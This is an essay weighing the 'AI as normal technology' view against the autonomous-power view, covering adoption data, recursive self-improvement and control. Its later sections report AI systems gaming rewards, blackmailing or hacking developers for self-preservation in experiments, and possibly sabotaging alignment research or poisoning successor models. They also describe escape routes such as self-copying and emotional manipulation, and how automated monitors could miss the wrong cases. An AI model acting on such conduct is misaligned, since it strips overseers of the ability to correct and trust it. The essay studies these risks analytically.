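Narayanan and Kapoor describe invention as a ladder in which each step lets a programmer get a computer to do a new task with less effort. Machine learning, for example, replaced hand-written instructions with training examples, and language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. They argue that people will still need to build applications even at the top of the ladder, and point to the systems that choose what people see on social media. These systems use general-purpose models to make the selection, but programmers still wrote the business rules, the interface and the rest by hand, which can come to about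 a million lines of code.

This example is now dated. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points out that engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. In software, at least, building the product is less of a bottleneck than it was in 2025.

However, some of the effort has moved into writing instructions for the AI. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Students often write toy operating systems as coursework, so there is plenty of code to copy, and Google reported no check for copying. Kapoor and his colleagues still accepted the result as further evidence that agents can work almost unaided for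 very long periods on certain tasks.

A capable model must also be reliable to be a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a food delivery app, which would not be useful if it worked only 80 percent of the time. Engineers had settled most of the technology behind the web by the mid-1990s, but developing uses for it took another ten or twenty years.

People also leave useful features unused. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. OpenAI removed that barrier, an awkward menu, with one release, but barriers inside organisations are usually harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example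 of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

A little arithmetic explains why a fast tool can have a modest effect. Suppose AI does 40 percent of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The work that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.6 for the unchanged part and 0.04 for the part that AI does:

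1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

If AI cuts the drafting in a 40-hour week from 16 hours to about 1.6, the whole job goes about 1.56 times faster, because the meetings, phone calls and approvals still take 24 hours. Even if drafting took no time, the job would go only 1.67 times faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, since earlier software had already made them efficient. Speeding up a task may also produce more activity without much benefit to anyone. If faster drafting lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, the court has twice as many to read, and neither client is better off.

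### Why high-stakes uses move slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where a mistake can ruin someone's life. In earlier research, they and their colleagues listed about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most use simple, decades-old statistical formulas that take in a few facts, and a person can see how each one affects the answer. They found none that used transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

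Safety is a major reason for the delay. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Somebody would probably have noticed this problem in a formula with only five or six factors.

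Regulation also requires such caution. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the complaint that such rules can become too burdensome, but still predict that adoption will generally remain slow where the stakes are high.

Their evidence for this is better than their evidence about offices in general, because it includes a mechanism as well as a pattern. But it covers only official decisions and regulated products, and people can ask a chatbot about chest pain without waiting for a regulator to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so their case for gradual economic change is no reason to expect misuse to spread gradually too.

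### What happened when factories bought electric motors

The main historical comparison behind the normal-technology view is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so every machine had to stand within reach of the shaft. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft improved their factories only slightly.

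The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows this change between 1880 and 1930 and considers the energy it saved less important than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital. As the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains, buildings no longer had to support heavy steel shafts, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers had more freedom in how they did their jobs.

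Electricity took decades to make businesses more efficient. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but there was little sign of efficiency gains in 1900, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David (1989) used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity as much as economists expected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite his work, put the delay for electricity at nearly forty years.

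They write that owners hesitated because electric power brought no substantial gain until they redesigned their factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) complicates this explanation. It compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, and finds that those that electrified gained a great deal while many others still went without. The study suggests that some owners could not raise the money for new equipment and some had no good supply of power.

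That makes electricity a weaker guide to how long AI will take. A small firm can subscribe to an AI model immediately and at little cost, through an internet connection it already has. If lack of money and power lines caused much of the forty-year delay, AI should spread considerably faster, although firms will still have to redesign their work themselves. David also stresses that the change from one technology to another depends on circumstances and earlier choices. His history therefore supports the general claim that AI will take longer than enthusiasts expect much better than it supports a specific estimate of forty years.

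### Why people might end up supervising AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Capability can jump when a company releases a new model, but power grows more slowly, as people hand over passwords, budgets and legal authority, which they can stop doing at any point.

Critics reply that intelligence has always brought power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people such as physicists. A clever enough AI could likewise hire people and other AI systems. That is a fair point about an AI that already has money, but Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with the earlier decision to let it have money.

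If people keep that decision, somebody has to make it every day, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Narayanan adds specification, or working out exactly what the system should do. An accountant might stop preparing tax returns and instead set the rules for a system that prepares them, check the unusual ones and answer to the tax office when one is wrong. People today may find it hard to see this as work, just as people before industrialisation, most of whom did manual labour, would have had trouble recognising many later jobs as work.

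Narayanan's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now have the profession growing for decades. Narayanan adds that this does not seem to be because anyone has identified something that radiologists do better than AI. The usual explanation is that AI automates tasks, while a job is a bundle of many tasks. He wonders whether a job might be more than the tasks in it. Patients, colleagues and courts may want a particular person to be responsible for a diagnosis, even if AI spotted the tumour first.

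*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises an obvious difficulty with the comparison to the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is much less obvious what they could turn to if machines replace brains.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of people and computers. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, he promoted such teams and argued for nearly twenty years that one person with one computer could beat the strongest computer. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that advantage ended around 2013, after which the human partner was useless. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards fast calculation, while most work runs into other limits, such as missing knowledge or unpredictable events. The critique cites protein folding in response, where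 researchers were stuck at about 40 percent accuracy and didn't know how much improvement was possible until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

A supervisor does not have to be better than an AI system at its task. A company's auditors catch traders who hide losses, even though they would make poor traders themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI, but their theory does not specify how many supervisors that will take. If one accountant can check the work that fifty used to do, the other forty-nine will need new jobs even though people are still in control.

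### What firms and workers have done so far

Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, looks much more widespread when measured by users than by hours of use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

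Those figures are two years old. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI has since risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The Bureau asked the same question throughout, so a change of wording did not cause the rise. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. The pace may well increase, since late adopters can copy what worked for others. But the survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI.

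The share of firms that use AI has risen modestly, while spending on it has grown much faster, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Some firms are therefore using AI much more heavily than before, and a yes-or-no survey of whether firms use it doesn't measure that increase.

Larger companies are further along in adopting AI but have gained less from it than their efforts suggest. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending AI agents across their business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its respondents judge their own results, so the survey is better evidence of the direction of change than of exact levels. The flat profit figure is somewhat more believable because McKinsey has an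 incentive to report a rising one.

The gap between activity and results is clearest in software, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. In work that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula fits these numbers well. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but finish software only 1.3 times as fast, writing code would have to be about 36 percent of the whole job, with planning, testing, reviewing and fixing making up the rest. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from a 180 percent rise in activity, which is the top of the range and not the same as a rise in speed. The missing downloads are harder to explain. A bottleneck inside the programming team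 could explain why it releases less than it writes, but programming tools can't remove the limit set by people's lack of interest in another app.

Evidence about jobs is more disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to study employment in occupations that AI can largely do, such as programming and customer service. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Either change could have hurt young programmers even if AI had no effect. The first version of the study, in 2025, compared workers within the same firms to account for this, but a firm may also have reasons unrelated to AI for hiring fewer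 beginners.

Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the wider economy. They cite his observation that American unemployment is below 5 percent, growth is about average, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. He and Brynjolfsson's team could both be right, because an occupation can grow while employers hire fewer new graduates. Hiring fewer graduates would be a problem for the idea that people will supervise AI, because supervisors usually learned their judgement by doing routine work as beginners. Firms that stop hiring beginners may have nobody qualified to check the machines in ten years.

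### Has AI already spread faster than anything before it?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the much slower growth of Netflix, Instagram and Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the chart badly misleading. Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged a subscription, Spotify required an invitation, and Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads turned out to be somewhat disappointing. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million.

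People who see AI as a normal technology distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, many of them to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

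*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with the personal computer. Within three years, 20 percent of American adults had adopted the personal computer, while AI reached 40 percent in two. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this gap might disappear after accounting for the price of a computer and the hours people spent on it. According to the critique, smartphones, search engines and social media are much closer to AI, and all of them spread within years. It adds that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI directly into their own software, and probably the heaviest users too.

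The critics are right that, among consumers, an app on a phone people already own should spread more like a search engine than like a machine that cost several weeks' wages. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they no longer dismiss the feeling of being swept along as an illusion. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home. Now they can use a new AI feature the day they hear of it, so even people who ignore it have to decide to do so.

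Their argument about organisations still holds despite this concession. Search engines spread within a few years because a person could start using one without asking anybody. A hospital that wants AI to order tests has to involve its doctors, insurers, lawyers and patients, and making the app more convenient will not get them all to agree.

### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The arithmetic of bottlenecks can also be used to argue against Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI speeds up 40 percent of a job tenfold, the whole job goes 1.56 times faster. At 80 percent, it goes about 3.6 times faster, and at 95 percent nearly 7 times. Each additional percent of the job adds more speed than the last. Progress could therefore look unimpressive for years and then become very fast, without any sudden jump in the technology.

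There are signs that this could happen in office work. An agent that can operate ordinary software through a browser saves a firm much of the cost of connecting its old systems to AI. Agents can also test code, write manuals and answer customers' questions. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, as some manufacturers built new factories for electricity instead of rebuilding old ones. Its competitors may then have to reorganise too or go out of business.

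As with recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hardest bottlenecks to remove are in the outside world. Narayanan argues that AI developers have already learned most of what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, and it can learn only as fast as people let it do things. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades because developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but could not get much of it until the cars were already fairly safe.

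This reply is convincing for medicine, transport and other fields where a test takes months or a failure can kill, but much less so for advertising, translation or software, where a firm can try something and undo it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor's general forecast of "decades" may therefore be right for hospitals and wrong for advertising agencies, and it does not distinguish clearly enough between such cases.

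### What would count against the view?

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI affects society when people use it, and that there are many steps between a new ability and its use. They describe this claim as almost a tautology to anyone who shares it. Hardly anyone could disagree, which is a problem for a forecast. Their forecast allows for rapid technical progress, so benchmark scores are almost useless for testing it. Observing what happens in hospitals, firms and labour markets is a much better test.

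Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test of whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. It is if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, and it probably is not if it overwhelms them within months. He also suggests watching whether electricity, computing power and data continue to limit AI, and whether audits and incident reports reduce harm.

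The evidence about software suggests a more precise test. So far, AI has increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software released, and downloads have not risen to match. If releases and downloads began to rise as fast as code, the stages after coding would no longer be holding output back. Similar results in several unrelated industries within two or three years would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. So would hospitals or courts letting the newest models make serious decisions within a year or so of release, if errors stayed low without human checks.

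Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that trained people would keep up with AI at forecasting and persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these predictions are already false or soon will be. If the critique is right, they have underestimated how often AI can outperform people, and their picture of human supervisors becomes harder to believe. Their account of slow diffusion could still be correct, because a firm may take ten years to make good use of an AI that forecasts better than any of its staff.

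Slow adoption so far is only weak evidence for the normal technology view, because the other two views also predict it. Even if AI is going to change the economy rapidly, adoption would be slow in the early years, while AI still does less than half of most jobs. The forecasts should diverge as AI takes over more of each job. If output then rises steadily over many years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the pace. If output barely rises, those who hold the mirage view will have the better case. If it multiplies within a few years, the comparison with electricity will have failed.

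## Could AI become a power of its own?

The normal-technology forecast relies on slow steps between a new model and its use, but AI companies face very few of these steps when they use their own models. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can start using a new model to build better AI as soon as colleagues have trained it, without persuading a hospital board or a regulator. People who take the autonomous-power view therefore expect AI to transform AI research long before it reorganises hospitals or courts.

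Their full argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become as good as experts at AI research.
2. Their research produces better AI, which does research faster still, so progress accelerates.
3. The resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Once such a system is acting against people, they cannot regain control.

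Someone can accept any of these premises and reject the next. A person who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95 percent each, the result is 77 percent. Fairly small disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to very different levels of alarm. This calculation leaves out routes to the same outcome that don't require every premise, such as people voluntarily handing over control.

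### AI 2027 and its record

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company through a series of models, each of which helps build the next. The story has two endings. In the worse one, the United States and China each rely on a superintelligent system to defend them against the other. Neither system has the goals its makers intended, and instead of defending their countries, the two make a deal with each other. In the better ending, the company slows down, and a mediocre set of controls helps people survive long enough to muddle through.

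The group behind the scenario, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Although the scenario is called *AI 2027*, the group expects recursive self-improvement to begin in the next two to ten years. It also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but the scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the keenest users set the pace. In one survey the group cites, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI every day or several times a week.

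Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would gradually take over more of AI research, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. Progress can accelerate smoothly and still become very fast, and the two sides disagree about how fast it will get.

Some of the scenario's predictions can already be checked. It predicted that the US military would sign contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the Defense Department signed $800 million worth with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around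 the middle of 2029. However, the group was grading its own predictions, and 2025 was the easy part to predict because the scenario's dramatic acceleration comes later.

### When does research speed itself up?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not. Better machines speed up research, but each discovery uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. In farming and chipmaking, firms have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

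A simple model shows which effect is stronger. In this model, efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The model assumes that AI does all the research, so the pace of research is proportional to AI's efficiency.

At r = 2, total research has to grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41, to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last. But AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41 / 2 ≈ 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much new research as the last, and AI that works twice as fast needs twice as long to do it. In general:

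time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Progress accelerates without outside help only if r is above 1. At r = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years, which is impossible. The model leaves out limits on computing power and experiments, one of which would slow progress before that point. An AI system might suggest a better training method in a minute, but the company may still have to run thousands of chips for a month to find out whether the method works.

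### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. However, an agent-workday measures only time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds to the total.

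The same figures suggest that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, and did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also notes that its researchers ran more experiments per person than before, but they had much more computing power.

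Later in September, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would mean AI identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, testing a solution and deploying it without a person.

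The index is not fully independent, because Anthropic compiled it and Claude did the grading. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A consistent bias in the grading would distort the index's level more than its trend, and a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be only an artefact. But the index measures who does the work, and a company can automate a quarter of its tasks without making discoveries any faster.

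Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report a rare test from outside the companies. They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's account, in which agents carry out research well and people still decide what is worth doing.

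Skeptics call this missing ability "taste", and its absence is the best objection to the premise that AI will become an expert researcher. A laboratory with a thousand tireless engineers would waste most of their time if nobody there knew what to try next. But the gap may be closing. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 did about as well as human researchers at making research decisions, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and the test covered choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing the project itself.

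### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration. They start from evidence that AI's efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs, such as staff and chips for experiments, have also roughly tripled. This puts r at about 1. In the simple model, research speeds up in proportion to efficiency. That overstates the speedup while people still do much of the work, so they also estimate how much a better AI model helps researchers.

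For this they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On their numbers, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points between early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and Opus 4.8:

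4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is a gain of about 9 percent per point, three fifths of what the loop needs. With these values, the simple model implies that if companies stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of efficiency would take roughly a third longer than the last.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves write. It comes from a staff survey and measures help with engineering, which is only part of research. METR (2026) found that a similar survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to judge such benefits accurately. A smaller benefit would make the loop even weaker.

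Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably been worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. Inputs may be growing faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but a small amount of new data could reverse it.

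Less formal evidence also suggests that the loop has not taken off. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether AI capabilities jumped in early 2026 because AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. He thought other explanations were more plausible but could not rule this one out.

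Even a strong loop could stall. As in office work, speeding up some steps helps less and less once the others take up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real but temporary acceleration. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Computing power could be a harder limit, because some of the best algorithmic improvements work only in very large training runs.

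The AI Futures Project replies that such limits reflect how much data and experience today's AI needs. Developers took decades to teach cars to drive, but teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, so no law of nature prevents fast learning. This is a good argument against a fixed speed limit, but a weaker one about when AI will learn that quickly. Evolution has already adapted a teenager's brain to moving through the world, and nobody knows how long it would take to give a machine an equivalent start.

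Acceleration might also stay narrow. AI improves most easily where a program can check the answer, so the loop could produce systems that are exceptional at mathematics and programming but mediocre at running a company or negotiating a treaty. This possibility weakens the argument that faster research would lead to AI that surpasses people in general. Such systems could still threaten computer security, where skill at software would be enough to do harm.

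Outsiders may learn late that AI research is accelerating. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Waiting for AI research to be fully automated would be a mistake, because AI could speed it up considerably while people still do part of the work. METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility.

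### Where would unintended goals come from?

A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if its actions reliably push towards some outcome, as a thermostat pushes towards a set temperature. It doesn't have to want anything. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results they can measure, which are seldom exactly the results they want. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, because that earned a higher score.

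Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a fault could survive in an important system. They argue that a company would try the system on minor jobs before trusting it with serious ones, and an overly literal system would fail at the minor ones. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. In 2025 Grok's makers released an update without checking how it would interpret an instruction to avoid political correctness, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler". The example is good evidence that companies can be careless, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since people noticed the fault within hours and the company took the system offline.

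A fault that does not show up in tests would be much more dangerous than one that does. Amadori and colleagues point to experiments by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, though the systems were not yet capable enough to succeed. These experiments are evidence that training can leave such behaviour in a system. But researchers had designed the situations to provoke it, so the results give little idea how often it would appear in ordinary work.

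Automating AI research would make unintended goals harder to catch, because AI systems would help to train and test their successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a blog post, raises the possibility that these systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. OpenAI hopes for the opposite effect, since an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In the related paper of the same title, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, because existing benchmarks do not show this.

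Anthropic has made an early attempt to measure its safety effort. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the part that AI agents used, Raj reports. These percentages understate the effort because safety research often needs less computing power than training does. The amount of effort matters less than whether safety methods keep working as models improve. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, warned that research might accelerate just as dangerous new capabilities appeared and established alignment techniques stopped working.

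### Why would it resist shutdown?

The idea that gathering resources helps with most goals also applies to avoiding shutdown. An agent assigned to keep a website online cannot do that if someone switches the agent off, so preventing shutdown serves its goal.

This is true of an agent that pursues its goal without limit, but most jobs have limits. An agent that books a train ticket has nothing to gain from a second data centre, and developers can train agents to treat an order to stop as part of the job. The premise is more convincing for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over months, such as increasing a company's profits, and companies have good commercial reasons to build such systems. Whether training would make such a system accept an order to stop is a practical question. Passing a test with little at stake would be weak evidence that it would stop when the stakes were high.

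### Could people take control back?

Amadori and colleagues describe several ways in which a superintelligent system could escape human control. It might copy itself to computers that its developers cannot reach. It might win over influential people or the public by cultivating emotional attachment. People might also build it so deeply into power grids and other services that switching it off would cause a disaster. Those who believe such a system is coming do not expect to be able to correct its goals afterwards, so they want alignment solved before it is built.

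Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to restrict and monitor AI systems, and Anthropic already does this on a large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human, according to Mint.

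These numbers support both sides. A company can evidently supervise tens of thousands of agents without employing as many supervisors. But automated systems do almost all of the checking, and people see only one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the reviewing systems had the same faults as the agents, they might send the wrong 50 cases to people.

The AI Futures Project accepts that controls work while AI is close to human level and thinks they can provide valuable time, but it expects them to fail later. It compares the problem to espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes you know which programs you can trust. A spam filter, for example, never secretly helps spammers. An intelligence agency cannot assume its own staff are loyal, so it worries about this constantly, however good its passwords are. The AI Futures Project sees alignment in AI as the equivalent of this loyalty, and argues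 that using one AI system to guard against another helps only if at least one of them is trustworthy.

Much then depends on how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in areas such as persuasion, because chance and stubbornness leave little room for improvement. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit. The fastest sprinters reach about 25 miles per hour, for example, but much higher speeds are possible. The project concedes that people may already be near the limit in forecasting.

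Their argument makes superhuman ability plausible, but it doesn't show that such ability would defeat every safeguard. A system would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain both, until robots could do that work. This last premise is the hardest of the five to test, because people have experience only with systems they can still stop. Experience with today's agents, including the incidents of 2026, can show how controls fail on those systems.

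### Could people lose control gradually?

A sudden takeover needs all five premises. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) proposed a slower route, gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to rebel or hide its intentions. In their scenario, employers replace workers with AI and then let it make business decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. AI runs more and more of the administration, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour and taxes have less reason to listen to them. Institutions slowly stop serving people, who by then can no longer change them back.

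Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a related path to collapse, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption pile up, each weakening society's ability to cope with the next.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios all the feedback makes matters worse, while people watch their own decline and do almost nothing about it. He thinks this is unlikely, because people act on how they interpret a technology as well as on what it does. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and bring it down, even if they were wrong. Fear of AI could similarly lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict long before AI could run a government. He calls this a "social singularity", an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI.

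There is already some evidence of resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Jedlička's criticism is fair, because the gradual scenarios are less plausible without such reactions.

However, people may resist the wrong thing. A data centre is large, noisy and easy to find, while gradual disempowerment would consist of thousands of convenient decisions, such as a council letting AI rank housing applications because it is cheaper. Few of these would provoke protests. Jedlička compares technology to a door that people may choose not to walk through, but his own example, the development of modern weapons, shows how hard it is to refuse a technology that a rival may adopt first. Social conflict could also make the outcome worse if frightened governments handed more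 power to AI systems to keep order. His argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but it doesn't make it much easier to predict where society would end up instead.

### What if AI stays obedient?

The dominance doctrine, in which the first owner of an obedient superintelligence overpowers everyone else, depends only on the first two premises.

In the simple model, a small lead could grow. Suppose two companies run the loop at r = 2, one six months behind the other, and each takes a year to double its efficiency for the first time. After the leader's first doubling, it is about 1.5 times as efficient as its rival. After its seventh, just over three years in, it is about seven times as efficient. At r = 1 the ratio between them would stay the same, and at r = 0.5 it would shrink until the two companies were almost level.

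Amadori and colleagues describe how a leader with such an advantage might use AI to design missile defences or cyberattacks that disabled its rivals' nuclear weapons. Those weapons now deter attacks because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Without that threat, the leader could force every other AI programme to stop. Some supporters of this strategy hope that a coalition of democracies will gain the advantage first and use it to negotiate limits on AI. But whoever controlled the system within the winning country would have little reason to fear courts, voters or the army. An engineer could also hide a backdoor in the system and use it to seize power.

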